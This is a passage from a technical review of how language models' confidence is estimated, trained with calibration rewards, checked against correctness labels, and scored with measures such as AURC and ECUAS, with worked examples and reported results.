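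The test measures how far S is from 1. Suppose a model's answers about Australia's capital are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and it states a confidence of 0.95 in each. Then S is 3.8 and the deviation is 2.8. A sum below 1 need not be a fault, because the sample may have missed some possible answers, but a sum well above 1 is clearly inconsistent.

The average deviation was 5.055 for stated probabilities and 4.132 for the probability of "True". A deviation of 5 means that the probabilities add up to 6, as they would if six incompatible answers to one question each had probability 1. Sample agreement always has a deviation of 0 because shares of a sample add up to 1, so this is not evidence in its favour.

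Matta and colleagues argue that it is fair to add up confidences from separate conversations, even though each followed a different chain of reasoning. The confidences all concern the same fact, so they should still fit together if the underlying beliefs are consistent. The calibration results also support adding them up, because far more of the answers would have been right if each chain had supplied good evidence for its own answer.

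*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes a remedy in which the model generates competing answers and states its confidence in each, and a program divides its confidence in the original answer by the total. If the stated confidence is 0.9 and the total is 3, the adjusted confidence is 0.3. When the total is below 1, the program leaves the confidence unchanged. The same study compared ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 questions. The answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be true for only 592 of the questions. Stated confidence therefore gives different information from the generation probabilities, even when neither is well calibrated.

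Scores stuck near 1 do well on the other consistency tests because a constant score of 1.0 would pass them all perfectly. For the two-fact questions, such as a film director's birthplace, the confidence in the full answer should equal the confidence in the director multiplied by the confidence in the birthplace once the director is known. Stated probabilities missed this by only 0.060 on average, against 0.257 for sample agreement, because the product of two scores near 1 is also near 1. The stated probability was also rarely higher for the harder question than for the easier one, and it hardly changed when the question was reworded.

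Matta and colleagues offer their tests to remedy the weaknesses of calibration as a criterion. In their main results, however, calibration error and AUROC already revealed the saturated scores, and normalisation was the only test described here that also did so.

The main results come from one model, but the researchers also ran nine others on 200 questions per task, and eight of these have SimpleQA results. Stated probabilities had a higher calibration error than sample agreement for six of the eight. The exceptions were two very small Llama models, one of which had a calibration error of 0.000 for its stated confidence, apparently because it gave 0 every time and got no question right. The paper is inconsistent about whether these models stated their own confidence or the Qwen model did so for them. The smaller runs include no results for the probability of "True" and no AUROC for stated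 confidence, so only the main model can be used to compare how well the three methods rank answers.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program rewards each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state a confidence q as well, and subtract its Brier penalty:

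reward = z − (q − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose an answer is right with probability p. The average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and subtracting this from p gives

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with p = 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36 if the stated confidence is 0.6 and 0.27 if it is 0.9, while an answer with p = 0.3 has at most 0.09. The expected reward is therefore highest for the Bayes answer under the generalised 0-1 cost, stated with its true confidence. Computing the reward requires only a correctness label.

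Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could write deliberate nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. The logarithmic score has the same problem even with the reward for correctness added. An answer that has probability p = 0.6 of being correct, and is given with that confidence, earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores can replace the Brier score if they are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

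They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate experiments. One used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. The other used mathematics problems. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then a numerical confidence score.

| Test questions | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | ECE, usual reward | ECE, calibration reward |
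|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other sets, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. It also improved on unfamiliar questions but was still poor. In the normalisation test, confidences in different answers similarly added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions.

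Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the newly trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The method helped less with ranking, where its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the average probability of the answer tokens. On mathematics, running a second large model trained to predict correctness gave the same ECE and ranked answers better.

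#### Follow-up work in 2026

Later studies disagree about whether the combined reward lowers accuracy, and so far they have not established a general loss. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That contest has only 30 problems, and the average across five mathematics sets fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a rise from 64.2% to 65.3% across eight mathematics sets.

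Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for accurate confidence. Average accuracy on the five sets was 60.8% and the ECE 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 with the combined reward. The penalty on the confidence is its absolute distance from a target, which is a weighted average of the answer's own correctness and the share of right answers among all attempts at the question. This penalty isn't a proper score. If 70% of attempts are right and the two weights are equal, the target is 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot distinguish right attempts from wrong ones then minimises its expected penalty by stating 0.85, although the true probability is 0.7.

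Wang, Luo and colleagues identify a different obstacle in the three models they examined, which rarely stated low confidence before training. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and the researchers prove that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. In their run, the combined reward improved calibration but not AUROC, because the model mostly moved between a few high confidence values.

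Their remedy is to train the model on examples in the ordinary way before training it with the combined reward. They generated 50 responses to each question, gave each response a target confidence halfway between its own correctness and the question's success rate, and selected equal numbers of responses for every target value. Adding this stage lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It also lowered the ECE of the four other training methods they tried. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward by having the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

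### Choosing among the three routes

The choice between token probabilities, repeated samples and asking depends mainly on what the provider returns and how many responses the user can afford.

| Access and budget | Reasonable first choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one direct answer | Sequence probability | Too low if the answer has many wordings |
| Token probabilities, one short extra call | Probability of "True" | May be near 1 for wrong answers too |
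| Text only, one response | Stated probability | Often near 1 for almost every answer |
| Text only, a few responses from a reasoning model | Average of stated probability and agreement | Ranks answers, but is not a probability |
| Text only, ten or more responses | Agreement | Too low if several answers are right |
| Control over training, many marked answers | Calibration reward | Less reliable on unfamiliar questions |

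The fourth row is based on Del and colleagues' most useful result. In mathematics, the unweighted average of agreement and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.842 with only two responses, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence alone and 0.794 for agreement alone with eight. The combination also did better in science and the humanities, though by smaller margins, and the exact weights made little difference. Needing fewer responses saves a lot of computation with a reasoning model, because each response includes a long chain of thought.

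Before relying on a model's stated confidence, a user can collect it for a few dozen varied questions and check how much it varies, which doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Cacioli's screening rule rejects a score that takes fewer than three distinct values, or that falls on the same side of 0.5 more than 95% of the time. A score that passes may still be badly calibrated.

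## Labelling answers right or wrong

Checking a system's confidence in an answer, however the system produced it, requires a label marking the answer right or wrong. The expected generalised 0-1 cost depends on class probabilities that nobody can observe, but the cost for any one answer is either 0 or 1, and the label records which.

A mistaken label affects the error rate, Brier penalty, calibration error and AUROC, since all of them depend on these labels. If a system gives a right answer with a confidence of 0.95 and the labeller marks it wrong, the Brier penalty rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. Labelling mistakes matter most for the best systems. If a system gets 4% of questions wrong and the labeller also rejects 3% of its answers by mistake, over 40% of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

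### Four kinds of labeller and where each fails

Most question sets come with reference answers, and most labellers compare the candidate answer with those.

Exact match is the simplest method. A strict version ignores only capitalisation and punctuation, so it rejects "JFK" if the reference is "John F. Kennedy". A looser version searches for the reference anywhere in the answer, so it accepts "Sydney, not Canberra" if the reference is "Canberra".

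Word overlap gives partial credit, and the researcher chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as right. A common measure, ROUGE-L F1, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has L words, the answer a words and the reference r words, then

F1 = 2L / (a + r)

Suppose the reference is "Charles Dickens" and the threshold is 0.3. The wrong answer "Charles Darwin" scores 2/4 = 0.5 and passes, while the right answer "The novel A Tale of Two Cities was written by Charles Dickens" scores 4/14 = 0.29 and fails. ROUGE-L recall, L/r, doesn't depend on the length of the answer, but a list of guesses passes if it includes the right one. Two related measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, compare runs of up to two and four words respectively. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations return 0 if either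 text is shorter than the measure's longest run, so "Canberra" scores 0 even when the reference is also "Canberra".

A language model can also judge an answer by reading the question, the reference and the candidate answer, then replying yes or no. Judges handle paraphrase well but can fail when the reference is only one of many valid responses. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on COLLIE, a set of tasks that ask for a text meeting stated requirements. A response can meet every requirement and have nothing in common with the reference, and judges tended to miss that such responses were valid unless the prompt allowed for them. A judge's verdict can also change with the wording of the prompt, or when the same prompt is run again.

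Human annotators mislabel answers when the reference is faulty and their instructions tell them to follow it. Santilli and colleagues asked their annotators whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and told them to ignore their own knowledge. Suppose a question asks which British man most recently reached a Grand Slam singles final in tennis, and another British man has reached one since the reference was written. Annotators with these instructions would have to mark the up-to-date answer wrong.

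### How often labellers agree with people

Santilli and colleagues compared seven labellers across eight methods of estimating confidence, four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters. The models answered each question in one short sentence. The researchers then had four people mark each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

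kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each mark 80% of answers right at random, they agree on 68% of them. Two labellers who also mark 80% right but agree on 90% of answers therefore have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.69. The table also shows the rank correlation between each labeller's verdicts and answer length. A negative value means that longer answers tend to be marked right less often.

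| Labeller | Kappa with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore, similarity of word vectors, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |

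The four people agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the two model-based labellers did about as well as another person would have. ROUGE-L scored zero at a threshold of 0.5, a common choice in earlier work, because F1 is low when an answer is much longer than the reference. With a one-word reference, an answer of a words has an F1 of at most 2/(a + 1), which is below 0.5 for any answer longer than three words. Almost every full sentence is therefore labelled wrong, whether or not it is correct.

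These figures measure how well a labeller judges whether an answer matches the reference. The people and the judge worked from the same reference, so the figures don't show whether it is right.

### Random errors and shared biases

Some labelling errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a labeller reverses each verdict at random with probability p, the AUROC becomes

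measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, two scores with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order doesn't change. The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 80% of the answers are right, the same error rate lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to a measured 0.70, because mislabelled right answers then make up a large part of the small group marked wrong.

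Labelling errors do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as answer length. Suppose there are 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group are right. Score A gives high confidence to all the short answers and none of the long ones, so its true AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Score B gives high confidence to 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever their length, so its true AUROC is 0.70. If the labeller wrongly rejects 30 of the 50 long answers that are right, and makes no other mistakes, the AUROC of A rises to 0.66 and that of B falls to 0.65. A now appears slightly better than B, and adding more questions of the same kind would not correct this.

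Santilli and colleagues prove that the bias can make a confidence score look better or worse than it is. The score looks better if the labeller tends to wrongly accept high-confidence answers and wrongly reject low-confidence ones, and worse if the errors are reversed. In their experiments, sequence probability had a rank correlation of −0.9 with answer length. It had a correlation of 0.7 with the labels from ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.1, but only 0.1 with the judge's labels. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive with real methods when word overlap supplied the labels, but came last when a language model supplied them.

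A classifier trained on biased labels learns the bias. Santilli and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict correctness from a model's internal activations. The output of a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, but the output of a probe trained on the judge's labels was uncorrelated with it.

Length is the easiest influence to measure, but other factors can also affect both the confidence score and the correctness label. Unusual words, for example, can lower a model's confidence and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same language model to estimate confidence and to judge the answers, since its mistakes may then affect both. This is a particular risk for methods that ask the model about its own answer.

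### What changed when people read the answers

Estienne and colleagues tested how much labelling errors matter in practice on questions from TriviaQA. They drew questions at random and removed those that nobody could mark fairly. Some had typing errors that made them ambiguous, some had answers that had changed over time, and some had reference answers that were nonsensical or even offensive. This left 455 questions. (The paper gives the size of the original draw as 450, which must be a mistake.)

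For 256 of these questions, the answers from every system contained one of the reference answers, and the researchers accepted them without further reading. They read and marked the answers to the other 199 by hand. For comparison, they also labelled the answers to all 455 questions automatically, using the same text match first and Gemini 3 Flash as judge where that match failed.

The error rate was lower under the human labels than under the judge's for all seven models. For Ministral-3-8B it fell from 0.369 to 0.237, a difference of about 60 answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 0.075 to 0.044, so about 40% of its apparent errors were correct answers. Some of the judge's strictness may come from its prompt, which asked whether the answer was equivalent to one of the references. A correct answer missing from that list would be marked wrong.

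For Ministral, the two error rates imply a kappa of at most 0.69 between automatic and human labels, which is lower than the judge's agreement with people in Santilli and colleagues' study. A judge that worked well on one model's answers may therefore be much less reliable on another's.

The labels also affected which method of estimating confidence had the highest AUROC. The table shows the two models for which the best method changed.

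| Model and method | AUROC, automatic | AUROC, human | ECE, automatic | ECE, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, sequence probability | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.174 | 0.306 |
| Ministral, probability of "True" | 0.807 | 0.895 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Ministral, stated probability | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequence probability | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.151 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, probability of "True" | 0.597 | 0.700 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
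| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated probability | 0.686 | 0.780 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

For Ministral, sequence probability ranked answers best under the automatic labels, and the probability of "True" ranked them best under the human labels. Switching from automatic to human labels lowered the calibration error of the probability of "True" but raised that of sequence probability by 0.132, exactly as much as the model's measured accuracy rose. The two increases match when confidences are too low throughout, because a higher accuracy is further from them. If confidences are too high, the same correction brings accuracy closer to them. An overly strict judge therefore makes underconfident methods look better calibrated than they are, and overconfident methods look worse.

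All 21 AUROCs in the comparison, for seven models and three methods, were further from 0.5 under the human labels, including one that was already below 0.5. Random errors in the automatic labels would produce this pattern but would not be expected to change the order of the methods. The order did change for Ministral, so some of the errors in its automatic labels were probably related to confidence. The order also changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is weaker evidence because its two leading methods were practically tied under the automatic labels and only about 20 of its answers were wrong under the human labels.

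### Picking the labeller that suits a method

In Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparison, 13 of the 14 scores, including G-NLL, ranked in the top three more often when the researchers chose the labeller that suited each score best instead of averaging over several judges. The frequency rose from 12.5% to 50% for the probability of the least likely token, and from 12.5% to 44.4% for the length-normalised sequence probability. Even for answer length, it rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. A researcher who copies a labelling method from an earlier paper can favour a new score by accident.

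#### Remedies

The study's main remedy is to use several judges with different models, prompts and random draws, compute the AUROC separately under each judge's labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, as large as many of the differences that papers report between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judge calls in the study cost about $40.

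The researchers estimated the standard deviation by repeatedly drawing judges from one fixed pool. In such a test, four judges halve the spread simply because averages vary less than single values. If every judge in the pool is too strict in the same way, as the automatic labels were on TriviaQA, the average is too strict as well, and this test could not reveal that.

Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, so no judge is needed. The study used programming problems with automatic tests and the COLLIE writing tasks. However, the uncertainty scores that worked best on these tasks differed from those that worked best on ordinary questions, so a method that does well on code still needs testing on trivia.

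Two further tests need no correctness labels. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions designed to have no answer. The other shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage and checks whether the model's uncertainty about the passage rises. Both can expose a score that doesn't reflect obvious difficulties, but neither can show whether 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

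The researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to summarise results across many models and tasks. Each combination of model and task counts as a game between two methods, and the method with the better result wins. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. The ratings make large tables easier to read, but they don't correct any errors in the labels used to compute the results.

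### A procedure for labelling

These studies suggest the following steps for anyone comparing confidence methods:

1. Screen the questions before looking at any results. Remove those that are ambiguous, out of date or have a faulty reference. Disagreement among judges helps to find them. When Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement, most had obvious problems, such as a reference that read "(Wild) at" where it presumably should have said "wild cat".
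2. Label all the answers automatically. A text match can settle the easy cases when answers are short, and a judge from a different model family can handle the rest.
3. Have people mark a random sample from the answers that the automatic labeller accepted and another from those it rejected, without seeing the confidences. They should be free to look up the facts when a reference seems wrong.
4. Report kappa and both kinds of error, and use them to correct the accuracy. Suppose the labeller accepts 70% of answers, and people find that 98% of the accepted sample and 20% of the rejected sample are right. The estimated accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.746.
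5. Check whether the labeller makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones, or on low-confidence answers than on high-confidence ones.
6. Rank the methods again under at least one other labeller with different weaknesses, and include answer length as a rival score. If length does nearly as well as the proper methods under one labeller and much worse under the other, the first labeller is probably biased by length.

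If the order of two methods still depends on which labeller is used, even when both labellers agree well with people, the data do not show which method is better. Marking more answers by hand is then more useful than adding another automatic labeller, especially for a very accurate model, because its few wrong answers largely determine the AUROC.

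## Scoring the answer and its confidence together

Even with reliable labels, it can be unclear which of two systems a user should prefer, because one may give better answers and the other better confidences. On the 455 TriviaQA questions whose labels Estienne and colleagues checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 10.8% of its answers wrong when the prompt asked for an answer and a probability together, and 11.9% when it asked for an answer alone. But the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.891 for the sequence probabilities of the plain answers. Combining the two measures requires weighing one against the other, and the cost to the user provides a way to do that.

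### The cost to a user with a known γ

For a user with rejection cost γ, let the coverage φ be the share of answers that the user accepts, and the selective risk R the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average cost per question is then

average cost = Rφ + γ(1 − φ)

Suppose a system gives five answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and those at 0.80 and 0.30 are wrong. A user with γ = 0.5 accepts the first four answers, one of them wrong, and rejects the fifth. The average cost is (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.30. Accepting everything would cost 0.40 and rejecting everything 0.50, so using the confidences lowers the average cost here.

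A user with γ = 0.3 accepts the first three answers and rejects the other two, at an average cost of (1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.32. Rejecting all five would have had an average cost of 0.30, so the confidences slightly harm this user, although they help another.

If every user has the same γ, this average is the only score needed. A company that passes rejected answers to a paid expert may know its γ well enough, but the developer of a general chatbot does not. A score at a single γ also ignores most of the information in the confidence value. At γ = 0.5, a wrong answer gets the same score whether its confidence is 0.55 or 0.99, because the user accepts it either way.

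### The area under the risk-coverage curve

One way to avoid choosing γ is to sort the answers from most to least confident and compute the selective risk at every possible coverage. For the five answers, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Plotted against coverage, they form the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is their average:

AURC = (1/N) × Σ (share of wrong answers among the i most confident), for i from 1 to N

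Here the AURC is 0.197, and lower is better. The best order of three right and two wrong answers gives 0.13, while a random order gives an average of 0.40, which is the error rate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any loss, so a graded cost for partly right answers would also work.

AURC depends only on which answers are wrong and on the order of the confidences. Halving all five confidences leaves it at 0.197, but the user with γ = 0.5 now rejects everything, and their cost rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Estienne and colleagues regard this insensitivity as a major flaw. In one test, they recalibrated VGG19, a badly overconfident 100-class image classifier. The calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.044, but the AURC only rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092, because the recalibration altered a few answers.

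The formula also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes. Stated confidences often break this assumption. Suppose a model states 0.95 for each of 100 answers, ten of which are wrong. The AURC can then be anything from 0.006 to 0.33, depending on the order in which the program lists the answers. TorchUncertainty's widely available implementation (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.risk_coverage*) sorts the answers without handling ties. Averaging over random orders of the tied answers would give 0.10, the error rate, which is the sensible value for a score that does not rank the answers at all.

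Several variants of AURC try to separate the ranking from the error rate. The excess AURC subtracts the best AURC possible at that error rate, giving 0.197 − 0.13 = 0.067 in the example. The normalised AURC divides this excess by the gap between the AURCs of the random and best orders, giving 0.067/0.27, or about 0.25. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses the normalised version to compare confidence scores for models that call other software. The comparison depended on the ranking measure. A modified form of G-NLL beat the original on all ten test sets by the prediction rejection ratio and on seven by normalised AURC, while the differences in AUROC were small and favoured each form on some test sets.

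### From one γ to a range of them

ECUAS, the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, also avoids fixing a single γ, but it keeps the rule that a user accepts an answer when its uncertainty is at most γ. Estienne and colleagues derive it in three steps.

#### The cost of the best decision at one γ

Write u for the stated uncertainty and ℓ for the actual loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The cost to a user who follows the rule is

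cost at γ = ℓ if u ≤ γ, and γ if u > γ

This is a proper scoring rule because the decision based on the true probabilities has the lowest expected cost by definition, so stating any other confidence cannot reduce it. It is not strictly proper, because any two confidences on the same side of the threshold have the same cost.

#### A weighted average over γ

The next step gives each γ a weight w(γ) that is zero or more, and adds up the costs. Users with γ below u reject the answer and pay γ, while the others accept it and pay ℓ. The total therefore splits into two integrals:

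total cost = ∫₀ᵘ γ w(γ) dγ + ℓ × ∫ᵤᵐ w(γ) dγ

The upper limit m is the largest uncertainty the best answer can have. With K answer classes it is 1 − 1/K, since the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/K. Honest reporting minimises the expected cost at every γ and therefore the weighted total, so the total is again a proper scoring rule.

Estienne and colleagues choose the weights w(γ) = α γⁿ⁻¹, where n is zero or more and α = (n + 1)/mⁿ⁺¹, which makes the cost 1 when u = m. A larger n moves weight towards users who mind rejection more.

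#### Infinitely many classes

Nobody knows how many answer classes an open question has, so the last step lets K grow without limit. Then m tends to 1 and α to n + 1, which leaves

n = 0: cost = u − ℓ ln u

n > 0: cost = uⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/n) × (1 − uⁿ) × ℓ

For n = 1, the second formula is u² + 2(1 − u)ℓ. ECUAS is the average of these costs over the test questions. Computing it requires only a correctness label and a confidence for each answer, not the full predictive distribution.

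The table gives the cost of a single answer.

| Confidence | Right, n = 0 | Wrong, n = 0 | Right, n = 1 | Wrong, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |

An answer with a confidence of 0 costs 1 whether or not it is right, because everyone with γ below 1 rejects it. At a confidence of 0.55, a wrong answer costs almost the same with either value of n. At 0.99, it costs more than twice as much with n = 0 as with n = 1, because the weight with n = 0 is 1/γ, which is much larger for users with a small γ. Users with γ between 0.01 and 0.1 then get the same total weight as those with γ between 0.1 and 1. With n = 1, every γ has the same weight.

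### Error rate plus Brier score

The formula for n = 1 turns out to be a sum of two familiar quantities. Let q = 1 − u be the confidence. A right answer costs (1 − q)², which is its Brier penalty. A wrong answer costs (1 − q)² + 2q = 1 + q², which is its Brier penalty plus 1. Averaged over all questions,

ECUAS with n = 1 = error rate + Brier score of the confidence

The published results confirm this. For Qwen3.5 9B with sequence probability, the error rate is 0.251 and the Brier score is 0.132, which add up to 0.383, and the published ECUAS is 0.382. The sum matches the published ECUAS to within 0.001, a difference due to rounding, in all 21 combinations of model and method on TriviaQA. Readers can therefore calculate this version of ECUAS from any older paper that reports the error rate and the Brier score for the same answers, without rerunning anything.

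Each answer's cost is one minus the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, so a system trained on that reward and tested with this score has the same target in training and testing.

The version with n = 0 resembles a logarithmic score, but it doesn't encourage deliberate nonsense, as a plain logarithmic penalty can. An answer that is right with probability 0.6, and is given with that confidence, has an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.77, while nonsense given with a confidence of 0 costs 1. This version differs from the logarithmic score in its treatment of right answers, which cost at most 1 however low their confidence.

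As n grows, the score approaches the error rate. For Flash Lite with sequence probability as the confidence, ECUAS with n = 128 is 0.120 and the error rate is 0.119. With the probability of "True" as the confidence for the same answers, ECUAS is 0.132, because a few correct answers had a confidence so close to 0 that their cost was still almost 1.

### The TriviaQA results

The table gives ECUAS, computed with the human labels, for all seven models that Estienne and colleagues tested. Sequence probability and the probability of "True" are scored on the same answers. The stated probabilities come with a separate set of answers, whose error rate can differ slightly.

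| Model | Sequence, n = 0 | "True", n = 0 | Stated, n = 0 | Sequence, n = 1 | "True", n = 1 | Stated, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.585 | 0.612 | 2.352 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.823 | 0.382 | 0.389 | 0.459 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.389 | 0.591 | 0.611 | 0.311 | 0.403 | 0.363 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.584 | 0.430 | 0.594 | 0.471 | 0.347 | 0.422 |
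| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.272 | 0.573 | 0.462 | 0.182 | 0.205 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.213 | 0.449 | 0.503 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.368 | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.073 |

With n = 0, sequence probability had the lowest cost for five of the seven models. The probability of "True" did best for Ministral, and stated probability did best for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter and rewording cannot lower its probability, sequence probability was best for all seven.

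Flash Lite's results show that a score based on ranking can miss a large difference between confidence measures. Sequence probability and stated probability are practically tied on AURC, at 0.025 and 0.024, but far apart on ECUAS with n = 0, at 0.272 and 0.462. The stated probabilities ranked the answers a little less well, were less well calibrated, and tended to be extremely high for wrong answers. The lower error rate of the answers with stated probabilities offset some of this in AURC but little of it in ECUAS.

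A simple benchmark is to replace all of a system's confidences with one number, its overall accuracy. With an error rate of r, the benchmark cost is r(1 − ln r) for n = 0 and r(2 − r) for n = 1. For n = 0, Flash Lite's stated probabilities have a cost of 0.462, well above the benchmark of 0.35, so a user with that weighting would be better off with the constant confidence. For n = 1, their cost is 0.188 and the benchmark is 0.204, so the stated probabilities are worth keeping.

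Across the table, 13 of the 21 combinations do worse than the constant with n = 0, including stated probability for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cost of 0.185 is the lowest in its row, but the constant's cost would have been 0.16. The comparison slightly favours the constant, which uses an accuracy measured on the same questions. It still suggests that choosing the best of three raw confidences matters less than recalibrating whichever one the developer chooses.

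#### How far to trust the numbers

The sample is small, and the results include no confidence intervals. Flash Lite's two prompts differ by only five wrong answers, 54 against 49. With n = 0, a single wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the average over 455 questions, so a few answers can decide a close comparison. The results also depend on the labels: under the automatic labels, stated probability for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had a cost of 0.465 instead of 0.185, worse than sequence probability.

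Estienne and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, to keep conditions consistent and costs down. The good results for sequence probability may not hold for a model that reasons before answering, since reasoning made answer probabilities much less informative in the experiments on image questions.

Two of the AURCs published for Ministral cannot be right. AURC is highest when every wrong answer is ranked ahead of every right one, which gives about r(1 − ln r) for an error rate of r. For Ministral's stated probabilities that maximum is 0.57, but the published value is 0.673. For its sequence probabilities the published value is 0.227, but with an AUROC of 0.880 at that error rate, the AURC can be at most about 0.15.

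A possible cause is how the AURC function in TorchUncertainty, the library the paper cites, handles confidences. Given one number per answer, the function treats the number as a binary classifier's output and ranks by the larger of q and 1 − q, so a confidence of 0.1 ranks as high as one of 0.9. Ministral's sequence probabilities were far too low, and this ranking would have scrambled their order. The paper does not describe how the researchers called the function, so this explanation is a guess. Flash Lite's two AURCs are within the possible range but are worth checking with another method.

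### Choosing n is a value judgement

The best method for Gemini 2.5 Flash depends on n. With n = 0, the cost for sequence probability is less than half that for stated probability (0.213 against 0.503), while with n = 1, stated probability has the slightly lower cost (0.113 against 0.121). More data could not settle which method is better overall, because the two values of n represent different users. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

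A developer who knows something about the users doesn't need n. If 80% of them have γ = 0.2 and 20% have γ = 0.05, the score can be the weighted average of the two costs, which is also proper. Alternatively, the developer can report the cost at three or four values of γ, so that each reader can look up the figure closest to their own situation.

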